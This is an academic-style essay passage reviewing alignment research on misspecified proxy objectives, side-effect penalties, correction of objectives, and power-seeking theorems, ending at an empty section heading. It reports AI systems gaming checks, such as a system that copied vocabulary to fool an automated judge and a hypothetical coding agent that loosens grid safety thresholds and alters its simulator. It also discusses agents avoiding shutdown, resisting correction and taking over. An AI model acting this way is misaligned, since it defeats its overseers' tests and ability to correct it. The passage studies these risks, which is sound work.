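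This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because omitting something important is a large error. The company's proxy differs from its utility by $C+D$, which can be anything from 0 to 14.14. Part of that difference is harmless. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks every outcome correctly. Adding 7.07 to the company's proxy therefore reduces the largest error to 7.07 without changing what the system does. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 14.14, and the actual loss is 5.86, the difference between 20 and 14.14.

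Limits can make the theorem useful even when the proxy stays incomplete, because they leave the system much less room to exploit what the proxy omits. If the designers require $C$ and $D$ to stay at 6.5 or above, their sum can only vary between 13 and 14.14. With a suitable constant added, the proxy is then wrong by at most 0.57 in any permitted state, so the state the system chooses is at most 1.14 worse than the best permitted one.

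The guarantee requires a bound on the error for every available plan, and testing doesn't provide one. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these causes a crash. The agent values the first three settings as people do but gives the crash 1, so it chooses the crash.

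With twenty switches there are about a million settings. Suppose the agent is wrong about just one. Its average error is about a millionth, and a test of 1,000 settings picked at random has a 0.1% chance of including the bad one. To have a 95% chance, the testers would have to check 95% of the settings. But the optimiser finds it every time, because the mistake makes that setting score highest.

Cross and colleagues prove a more general version. In a world that varies continuously, some proxy passes the test and still leads to the worst possible outcome, however small an error the designers tolerate and however rarely they let the agent exceed it. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy isn't particularly natural, and that they show only that it exists, without estimating how likely training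 is to produce one. The result therefore rules out a guarantee based on average agreement, but doesn't show that the worst outcome is likely.

Milder optimisation also makes rare errors common. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 drafts and a scoring program picks the best. If each draft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting a flaw in the scorer that gives it top marks, the winning draft will do so about 63% of the time. Wahi reports a real case in which a system revised its own prompt to get better ratings from an automated judge. After a revision that copied vocabulary the judge rated highly, the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

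Errors that look small can also add up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy reward is correct everywhere except in one intermediate state, where it is a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. The best policy under that proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever.

The error doesn't have to be small everywhere for the machine to choose well, because overrating a plan is more dangerous than underrating one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more general bound, under which the proxy needs to score at least one good plan about right and avoid badly overrating any plan, but can underrate all the others by any amount. This gives designers a reason to score unfamiliar plans low, although a machine built this way would also pass over some good plans.

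### Getting the weights wrong

The proxies so far have either left attributes out or been right almost everywhere. Designers could also list everything they care about but misjudge how much each thing matters. In the company's problem, a proxy that weights $A$ and $B$ 10% too heavily leads to about $(5.23, 5.23, 4.76, 4.76)$. The sum is 19.98 out of 20, and the product is 619 out of 625. This supports Grace's view that small errors spread over all our values would do far less harm than forgetting one of them. Even weights seven times too high lead to $(7,7,1,1)$, with a sum of 16 and a product of 49, whereas omission would have made the product zero.

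The result depends heavily on the shape of the constraint. Suppose the attributes themselves, rather than their squares, can add up to at most 20. Gaining one unit of revenue now always means losing one unit of diversity, so a system that weights $A$ and $B$ 10% too heavily gains from every exchange and continues until it reaches $(10,10,0,0)$. This error leaves the sum at 20 but reduces the product from 625 to zero.

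Cross and colleagues show that this danger is general. The frontier is the set of states in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If any state on the frontier is bad, some proxy that values every attribute will lead there. In their example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. This agent won't waste food for no reason, whereas one that ignores food altogether might.

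### Contracts are always incomplete

If people can't write a complete objective, they could accept that and plan to fix it later. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues for this by comparing objectives with contracts. In economics, a "complete contingent contract" specifies what each party must do, and what they receive, in every possible situation. People almost never write such a contract, though it would align a worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims.

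A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. People fail to foresee some situations, and decide that others aren't worth paying a lawyer to cover. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had broken them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels for most of these reasons in the design of AI objectives, and conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

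Contracts work fairly well even though they are incomplete. Suppose you pay someone for every box they carry across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around it although the contract doesn't mention vases, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the worker's care to the law and customs that surround the contract and supply its implied terms. The worker expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

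Kruel was right that real orders come with many limits, but most of those limits come from the surroundings, not the order itself, so a machine that receives only the text doesn't get them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can work out what a community would condemn and count that against an action. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes legal standards as a source of these norms, since people already use them to apply shared expectations to cases that nobody wrote down. Both proposals assume that a machine can interpret the norms correctly and that its objective gives them weight.

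If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have therefore suggested paying a fixed salary. Weaker incentives help because teachers have other reasons to teach well. A paperclip maximiser has no other reasons to act, so halving its reward for each paperclip doesn't change which plan is best. Weakening a reward can help when an AI's objective includes something else to protect. For example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its reward for considerate driving is unreliable.

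Another solution from economics is to sell the firm to the worker, who then bears the full consequences of every decision. For an AI that tags photographs, this might mean rewarding it for the health of the whole business, including its reputation, and not just for accurate tags. This would make the goal more complete because it covers more of what the owners want, but it would also remove a bound on the goal, since profit is open-ended.

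### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everything worth protecting might penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

$$r - \beta\, d(s; s')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the state $s$ has moved from a baseline $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking the eggs for an omelette. With a penalty, the agent breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth it, and walks around a vase because breaking it would save only a few seconds.

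The penalty doesn't need to be very exact. In the company's problem, suppose the system maximises $A+B$ but loses $\beta$ points for each unit by which $C$ or $D$ falls below its starting value of 7. With $\beta = 1$ it stops at $(5,5,5,5)$. Any $\beta$ between one seventh and seven leaves the company better off than at the start, by either the sum or the product, and above seven the system does nothing. So the designers could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction and the company would still be better off. But they have to measure the change in both $C$ and $D$. If the penalty covers only $C$, with $\beta = 1$, well-being falls to zero, and so does the product.

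The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is penalised for any irreversible change, including those other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. They also tried using the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, an agent in another simulation earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

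Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that step, taking into account the later consequences of both. They measure change by how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states, averaged over all possible states. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In their experiments, this combination of baseline and measure avoided the interference, the smashed vase and the indifference to scale, though they don't claim that it solves the whole problem.

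The method assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for an agent carrying boxes but not for one halfway through landing a plane. It also assumes that lost options are a reasonable proxy for harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that any general rule for minimising impact can work, because the right answer depends on the setting. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, though the patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them.

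### Correcting the objective in use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell test idealised versions of these remedies in their own model. In the simplest, the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values its attributes as the person would with the others held fixed. For the company at $(1,1,7,7)$, this is safe but useless, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units and the system can't raise revenue or engagement at all. From $(1,1,5,5)$, where there are 48 units to spare, it would reach the best possible state. The remedy assumes that the robot can hold constant many things that nobody has listed, and it helps only if there are unused resources.

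The person could also watch the robot and change its proxy at regular intervals, but this helps only under further assumptions. Otherwise, the robot could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a negligible gain in the proxy, so the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something in the proxy.

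The person then has to choose the right attributes for the proxy. The useful quantity is an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility rises for each extra unit of resource spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial R / \partial s_i}$$

In the company example, the sensitivity of $A$ is $1/(2A)$, and the sensitivities of the other three attributes have the same form. At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so $A+B$ is a good proxy until all four attributes reach 5. By Theorem 3, a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes improves utility as long as the robot stays close enough to where it began. Beyond that, the person has to update the proxy or stop the robot.

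This works only if the robot is slow compared with the person. Suppose it raises $A$ and $B$ by one unit a month. Someone who checks every month sees utility peak at 20 in the fourth month and drop to 19.48 in the fifth, and can stop the robot then. Someone who first checks after seven months finds utility at 14.14, or at zero if utility is a product rather than a sum.

Combining both remedies gives the best result. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. From $(1,1,7,7)$, the robot first trades diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises the sum to 18. It then trades well-being for engagement, which raises the sum to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method leads to the best possible state if utility and the constraint are suitably smooth and curved.

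But as Neth points out, the second trade requires somebody to measure well-being, and the company used a proxy because it couldn't. Neth adds that calculating sensitivities means measuring utility itself. Neth prefers a more modest strategy, in which people use the best proxy they have, stop when they notice that things are getting worse, and try to write a better one. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. This can't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the first step might be a mistake.

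*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a bound on the total loss over $T$ rounds of feedback that grows roughly in line with $\sqrt{T}$. The bound on the average loss per round therefore shrinks, becoming about ten times smaller with a hundred times as many rounds. One test used a tiny world with 729 possible policies and proxies so flawed that the policy they favoured ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles by true reward. A shrinking average is reassuring only if people can recover from the early losses, as they can when a recommendation system annoys them for a month but not when a mistake is irreversible.

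Correction also assumes that the machine allows it, and a maximiser with an open-ended goal has a reason not to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this assumption, as does Neth. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare changing an AI's objective to renegotiating a contract, where one party may have to pay the other to accept new terms, and suggest designing the first objective to be easy to change later. A deadline is one way to do that, since a machine whose goal expires on Friday loses at most a few days of paperclip production if someone changes the goal on Wednesday.

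## Whether most possible designs are harmless

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel suggested that "the nonhazardous subset of all possible outcomes might be much larger" than the subset in which a machine works perfectly but doesn't stop before it causes havoc. Several theorems on power-seeking seem to support the opposite view, that most goals give a capable agent a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Both could be right, because Kruel was considering all the machines people could build, while the theorems are about the goals a capable agent could have.

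### What to count

Harmless programs vastly outnumber dangerous ones, because almost no random string of characters would run as a program, and very few of those that ran would do anything interesting. But we can infer little from this about the programs people build deliberately, just as we can infer little about a bomb factory's products from the fact that most random mixtures of chemicals don't explode.

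Counting only programs that work gives a similar result. Payroll systems, spreadsheets and chess programs do a job and then wait for the next one. These programs are harmless mainly because they don't plan or can't affect much, so they are poor evidence about a machine that plans well and can affect a lot.

Kruel's count covers every way a project could turn out, including the many in which the machine never becomes clever. A count of goals covers only agents that can already pursue whatever goal they have. But to predict what will happen, we need to know about the systems that developers would keep and sell, which aren't a random sample of either programs or goals.

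There are also infinitely many possible goals, so "most goals" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight each one gets. For example, every goal of the form "make exactly $n$ paperclips" states a quantity. At a gram each, the whole Earth would yield about $6 \times 10^{27}$ paperclips, a 28-digit number. If every quota up to $10^{100}$ counts equally, almost all of them are too large for the planet. If we instead pick the number of digits at random from 1 to 100, about 72% are too large. If we weight the quotas by how often customers order them, none is too large.

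### A random policy and a random objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain why the answer differs so sharply between programs and goals. They compare choosing a policy (a rule for what the agent does) in complete ignorance with choosing an objective in complete ignorance.

Suppose a neural network with random, untrained settings controls a humanoid robot. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, harmless because it is too incompetent to achieve anything else, good or bad, without training. Now suppose a superintelligent robot maximises a score that a random network assigns to the robot's camera images. This robot is dangerous because it pursues a random objective competently. It will do everything it can to bring about the images that score highest, and a world that produces them may look nothing like ours.

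Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that makes random changes will struggle to get even one accepted, and an agent that does nothing leaves the grid running as it does today. A very capable agent might be scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

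This argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes. It doesn't apply to training an AI to imitate people, because that training scores the AI's actions instead.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a proxy objective must reveal about what its designers want if a very capable agent is to maximise it safely:

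$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\,D(V^\dagger \,\|\, b), \qquad b=\bar V+\frac{\bar\sigma}{2}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $r^*$ is the designers' true preferences, as a score between −1 and 1 for each outcome, and $\hat r$ is the proxy objective.
- $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the mutual information between them, the number of bits about the true preferences that the proxy contains. Designers who send a message of fixed length need at least this many bits.
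- $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold. An expected true score below it counts as a catastrophe.
- $\bar V$ is the expected true score when a capable agent maximises the best objective that contains no information about the designers' preferences or the world, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that score. Together they give the baseline $b$.
- $p_{\max}$ is the attainability of the easiest outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over the worlds the agent might find itself in, that a capable agent could bring it about.
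- $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far a coin with probability $v$ of heads is from one with probability $b$:

$$D(v\,\|\,b)=v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}$$

The threshold must lie between the baseline and the best expected score of an ignorant policy, so that doing nothing useful counts as safe but competently pursuing an arbitrary goal does not.

The paper explains the proof with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, but 60% of policies lead to safe ones, since acting at random usually changes little. A random policy is then safe 60% of the time, which meets the designers' requirement of at least 50%, but a capable agent with a random objective is safe only 1% of the time.

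Each outcome is attainable with probability $p$. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into $L = 1/p$ groups, only one of which is attainable. The designers write the objective before they know which group that is. The agent learns which group it is, then chooses the outcome in that group that ranks highest under the objective.

So the designers need a good choice at the top of every group. Without any information, each top choice has a 1% chance of being safe, and raising that to 50% takes at least $D(0.5\,\|\,0.01)$ bits:

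$$0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82-0.49 = 2.33$$

Outcomes are safe or unsafe independently of one another, so information about one group doesn't help with the next. Four groups need at least 9.3 bits, or about 2.3 bits per group. The designers would need more information, an average of 3.32 bits per group, if they made half the groups certainly safe and ignored the rest.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.29 gigabytes. Lowering the attainability to one in a trillion raises the bound to about 290 gigabytes.

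The smaller figure would fit on a CD, but every bit has to be about what the designers want. If people supply the bits by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit. Making 2.3 billion choices would take about 3,200 people a year, with each person making one choice every ten seconds for 2,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designers might need millions or billions of these records as alternatives. Nobody has measured attainability for a real system, and the bound is proportional to $1/p_{\max}$, so its accuracy depends on a guess.

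### Similar outcomes

The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learned people dislike a poisoned river would learn nothing about a river with slightly more poison in it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove an extension in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Every outcome in a cluster has the same true score, and scores are independent between clusters. The same bound holds, except that $p_{\max}$ is now the attainability of the easiest cluster.

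They doubt that this helps much. They argue that if similar outcomes are about equally attainable, a cluster of them may be no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. This is true in the special case they analyse, where either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, but that case seems unusual. For example, it is easy to produce some future in which a factory makes a million paperclips and life goes on, but almost impossible to produce an exact future in which every raindrop also lands in a specified place.

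Suppose a cluster contains ten billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the cluster's attainability is still one in a billion. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 99.995%, and the lower bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits. A bound that small no longer gives us a reason to think that the objective has to be long, though it doesn't prove that a short objective would be safe.

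Limits on time and energy depend on this sort of pattern. Futures in which a machine uses very little energy tend to be alike in that the machine has had little effect on the world, and it can nearly always reach one of them by doing little. If low energy use were a reliable sign of safety, designers could convey a great deal with one number. Marklund and colleagues could fairly answer that some low-energy futures are terrible, so they don't form a cluster with a single score, and that a capable agent may find the exceptions. Their theorem doesn't establish how common those exceptions are.

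### Making the agent less capable

The bound also assumes an agent that finds the best plan for its proxy. For a weaker agent, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with $P_0$, a uniform distribution over the best ignorant policies, and let the agent choose a new distribution $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,E_P[\hat r]-D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

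where $D$ now measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. The number $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. At zero it stays with $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a maximiser. The solution multiplies the original probability of each policy by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the policy's expected proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In a made-up case with a million policies, half are truly worth 0.6 and half 0.4, and the proxy scores them correctly. The one exception is a catastrophic policy worth 0, which the proxy scores as 1.

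| $\lambda$ | Expected true value | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 95% |

The flawed objective is useful under a moderate amount of optimisation and ruinous under twice as much. The theorem is that some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ do better than the best ignorant policy, however few bits the designers can convey, unless the ignorant policies are all certain to turn out equally good. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true scores with random noise added. The gain could be tiny, and the proof doesn't give designers a way to find a safe $\lambda$ in practice. In the table, for example, the value still looks excellent at 20, just before it starts to collapse.

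Marklund and colleagues identify two common training methods that limit capability in roughly this way, keeping a language model close to its original version and stopping training early. They also suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works. Their bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes an objective fixed in advance. They leave open whether a system behaves as if it were maximising an objective after its training ends.

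### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem concerns agents that strip resources from regions they don't care about, but it leaves open how many agents would care too little about the region where humans live. Thorstad finds the theorem plausible but unsurprising, and compares such an agent to people who grind up coffee beans every morning because they don't care about the beans' welfare. He adds that designers choose how much weight the agent gives the human region. If that weight is large, the same mathematics implies that the agent would bring resources into the region.

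Thorstad also suggests simple repairs. Designers could have the agent estimate the probability that humans would judge a plan non-catastrophic, then either multiply the plan's score by that probability or reject the plan if the probability is too low. Multiplying works badly with an open-ended goal. If a takeover yields $10^{55}$ paperclips and ordinary production yields a million, the takeover still scores higher unless its estimated probability is below $10^{-49}$. A 99% cut-off would exclude the takeover however many paperclips it yields, if the agent's estimates are sound.

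*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains a theorem that does count goals. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. In the main example, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left with a few options, or a room on the right with slightly more.

To define "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of rearranging those rewards. Suppose that the agent can shut down, or stay on and then settle in either state A or state B, and that the rewards for the three final states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is better in the other four. If staying on led to 99 possible final states and all the rewards were different, it would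 be better in 99% of the orders. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if one action leads to a copy of all the options that another leads to, and perhaps more, then the first action is optimal under at least as many of the rearranged rewards as the second, provided that the agent can't reach either set of options any other way.

They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big]$$

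where $R(s)$ is the reward in that state, $V_R^*(s)$ is the most total reward the agent can get starting from there, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can remain where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

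The tendency depends on the agent's foresight. An agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to prefer either room if the rewards are independent and drawn from the same distribution, because the options inside a room don't affect the reward for entering it. The tendency also depends on how hard the agent is to satisfy. Suppose there are 100 possible final states, one of which is shutdown, and the goal gives 60 of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. In 60% of the possible rearrangements of these scores, shutdown already has the highest score, so the agent gains nothing by staying on. If all 100 scores are different, it gains by staying on in 99% of the rearrangements.

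Turner and colleagues prove this for optimal policies, and leave it to later work to extend the result to policies that training actually produces.

### From keeping options open to taking over

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a catastrophe requires much more than the theorems establish. Power may be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, since agents usually have several goals. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe also needs agents to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and they might pursue less.

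Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that far-sighted ones would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is just the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that an agent that avoids shutdown would also take over. An open-ended goal can give an agent a reason to take over, which a bounded goal usually doesn't.

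In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can't leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If there are 98 ways to count sheep and only two other final states, the same method of counting implies that 98% of the rearranged rewards favour Dreamland. So either most agents would choose to go there, in which case we have an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. But if agents group similar states together, we can't infer much from the number of states on either side of the comparison.

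I think a defender's best answer is that only choices that matter to the agent should count. An agent that cares about the outside world gains nothing from being able to choose which sheep to count, but it may gain a lot by staying switched on. This answer seems right, but it requires knowing something about what the agent cares about, which the counting argument was supposed to avoid.

Thorstad also questions whether the rearrangements are informative about any actual agent. Somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 maximises those values, not the values with the numbers swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one. The rearranged values are a worry only if we have reason to think the agent could easily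 have ended up with them.

Turner and Tadepalli offer such a reason in a later paper. They conjecture that different settings of the reward function would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. On that view, most settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that the conjecture goes well beyond what they have proved. The conjecture also leaves open which settings developers, who don't choose at random, would pick.

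### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants the assumption that the desires are random and asks what would follow on average, whereas the milk-fetching example showed only that some goals don't reward hoarding. Gallow finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more choices later. This partly supports Bostrom, but it falls far short of showing that catastrophe is the default outcome.

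These biases can also conflict. A takeover might give an agent more control while leaving its survival to chance in a war. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could even close off options, since it may leave fewer agents to interact with. Replying to readers of an early draft, Gallow admitted having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Gallow also said that critics should direct their objections at how the argument spreads probability over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. That question is a fair challenge to anyone who says that most goals lead to power-seeking.

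Other philosophers question the concepts behind the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would remove one of the three biases. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts as promoting a goal, an extra kilowatt-hour promotes almost every goal, but often by too little to be worth acquiring.

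Tarsney (2025) partly defends the power-seeking claim against Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. The agent's utility function is random, in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one option allows everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

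Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected score of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Tarsney uses examples of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

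The prediction is stronger for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless seeking it would require great sacrifices or they already expect to do very well without it. The argument predicts much less in a world with many rivals of similar strength, where no agent has a realistic chance of getting close to absolute power.

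The exception for agents that already expect to do well covers many bounded goals, such as the five-year paperclip contract, where a takeover could add very little. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that their goals may make them uninterested in power or make their power harmless.

### Designs that developers keep

Developers throw away designs that do nothing useful, so the many harmless failures Kruel expected don't make the remaining designs any safer. They also discard systems that behave badly in tests, which can make the rest safer. If $D$ means that a capable design is dangerous, $H$ that it is harmless and $K$ that developers keep it, then

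$$\frac{P(D \mid K)}{P(H \mid K)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(K \mid D)}{P(K \mid H)}$$

Suppose there are 99 dangerous designs for every harmless one. If developers keep one in 1,000 of the dangerous designs and half of the harmless ones, about 17% of the designs they keep are dangerous. If the danger shows only after release, they keep half of both kinds, and 99% of the designs they keep are dangerous.

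A count of possible designs can help with only the first ratio on the right, and only if the weights in the count match how often training produces each design. The theorems don't supply those weights. They treat goals equally when the goals differ only in which outcomes get which scores, whereas developers choose the training data, reward some behaviour and correct other behaviour. Marklund and colleagues come closer to the practical problem because they ask how much information must pass from the designers into the objective, but their answer depends on how independent and how attainable the outcomes are.

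So Kruel's claim is true of programs and probably of projects, but it doesn't show that a capable system is likely to be harmless. The theorems make it reasonable to worry about a capable agent with an arbitrary, hard-to-satisfy goal, but they don't show that developers are likely to build one. The second ratio depends on what the tests can detect, and a system that behaves well only while people can switch it off would pass about as often as a harmless one.

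## Whether understanding the designers' intent supplies missing limits

A foreman can fill the gaps in an order for paperclips because he knows what customers want. A machine clever enough to take over the world would presumably know this too, so perhaps nobody needs to write the limits down. Kruel raised this possibility in passing, and Loosemore developed it into an argument that the machine in the disaster stories couldn't exist.

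### Loosemore's incoherent machine

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) criticises stories in which a machine built to make people happy does something monstrous, such as putting everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip or rewiring human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. We would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed either plan, and Loosemore asks why anyone would call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

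His argument starts from the premise that such a machine would know that abstract concepts like happiness have blurred boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that a software update might have unexpected effects. It would also know that it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it stopped. When the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is exactly what a design error would produce, the story can continue only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

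Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under the doctrine, no evidence can make the machine doubt the reasoning behind a conclusion it has reached, even though it knows that its reasoning is fallible. Loosemore thinks a system with this contradiction at its core would break down on its first day or redesign itself to take in as much context as possible. In an earlier version of the argument, he said that a machine this confused about human pleasure would be just as confused about which end of a weapon to point at its enemies, so it would never become powerful.

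He assumes only that the machine is consistent, not that it shares our values. He also attributes the stories to one kind of design, in which the machine has an explicit goal statement and maximises expected utility. He favours "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, so no single statement of the goal can ruin everything. In 2014 he said that there were no working general intelligences of the first kind, while about seven billion people were working examples of the second. Today's language models are neural networks with no explicit goal statement, so he guessed better about architecture than many of his opponents did.

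The contradiction is harder to find than Loosemore suggests, because "this plan produces the most dopamine" and "my programmers would hate this plan" can both be true. A machine that doubts its own reasoning has grounds to recheck whether the plan produces the most dopamine, but unless its objective depends on why the programmers wanted dopamine, it has no grounds to ask.

Suppose the drip scores 100 by the dopamine measure and ordinary help scores 60. By the measure the designers had in mind, the drip scores −1,000 and ordinary help still scores 60. A machine that maximises dopamine picks the drip, even if it is certain that the designers meant something else. Now take a machine whose objective is whatever the designers meant, and which is 90% sure they meant dopamine. For this machine the drip has an expected score of

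$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1000 = -10$$

so it chooses ordinary help. It would need to be more than 96% sure before it preferred the drip. It also gains by asking first, since a truthful answer raises its expected score from 60 to 96. For the dopamine maximiser an answer is worth nothing. Both machines could be equally clever and equally aware that they make mistakes.

Loosemore proposes "checking code" that would compare the machine's motivation with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore replies that a machine required to check before acting would have to check before rewiring anyone. This is right if every plan must pass the check before the machine takes any step of it, but not if approval is a score to maximise, because rewired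 programmers would approve of everything. Somebody still has to build the check and choose between these two designs.

### The first version comes before the clever one

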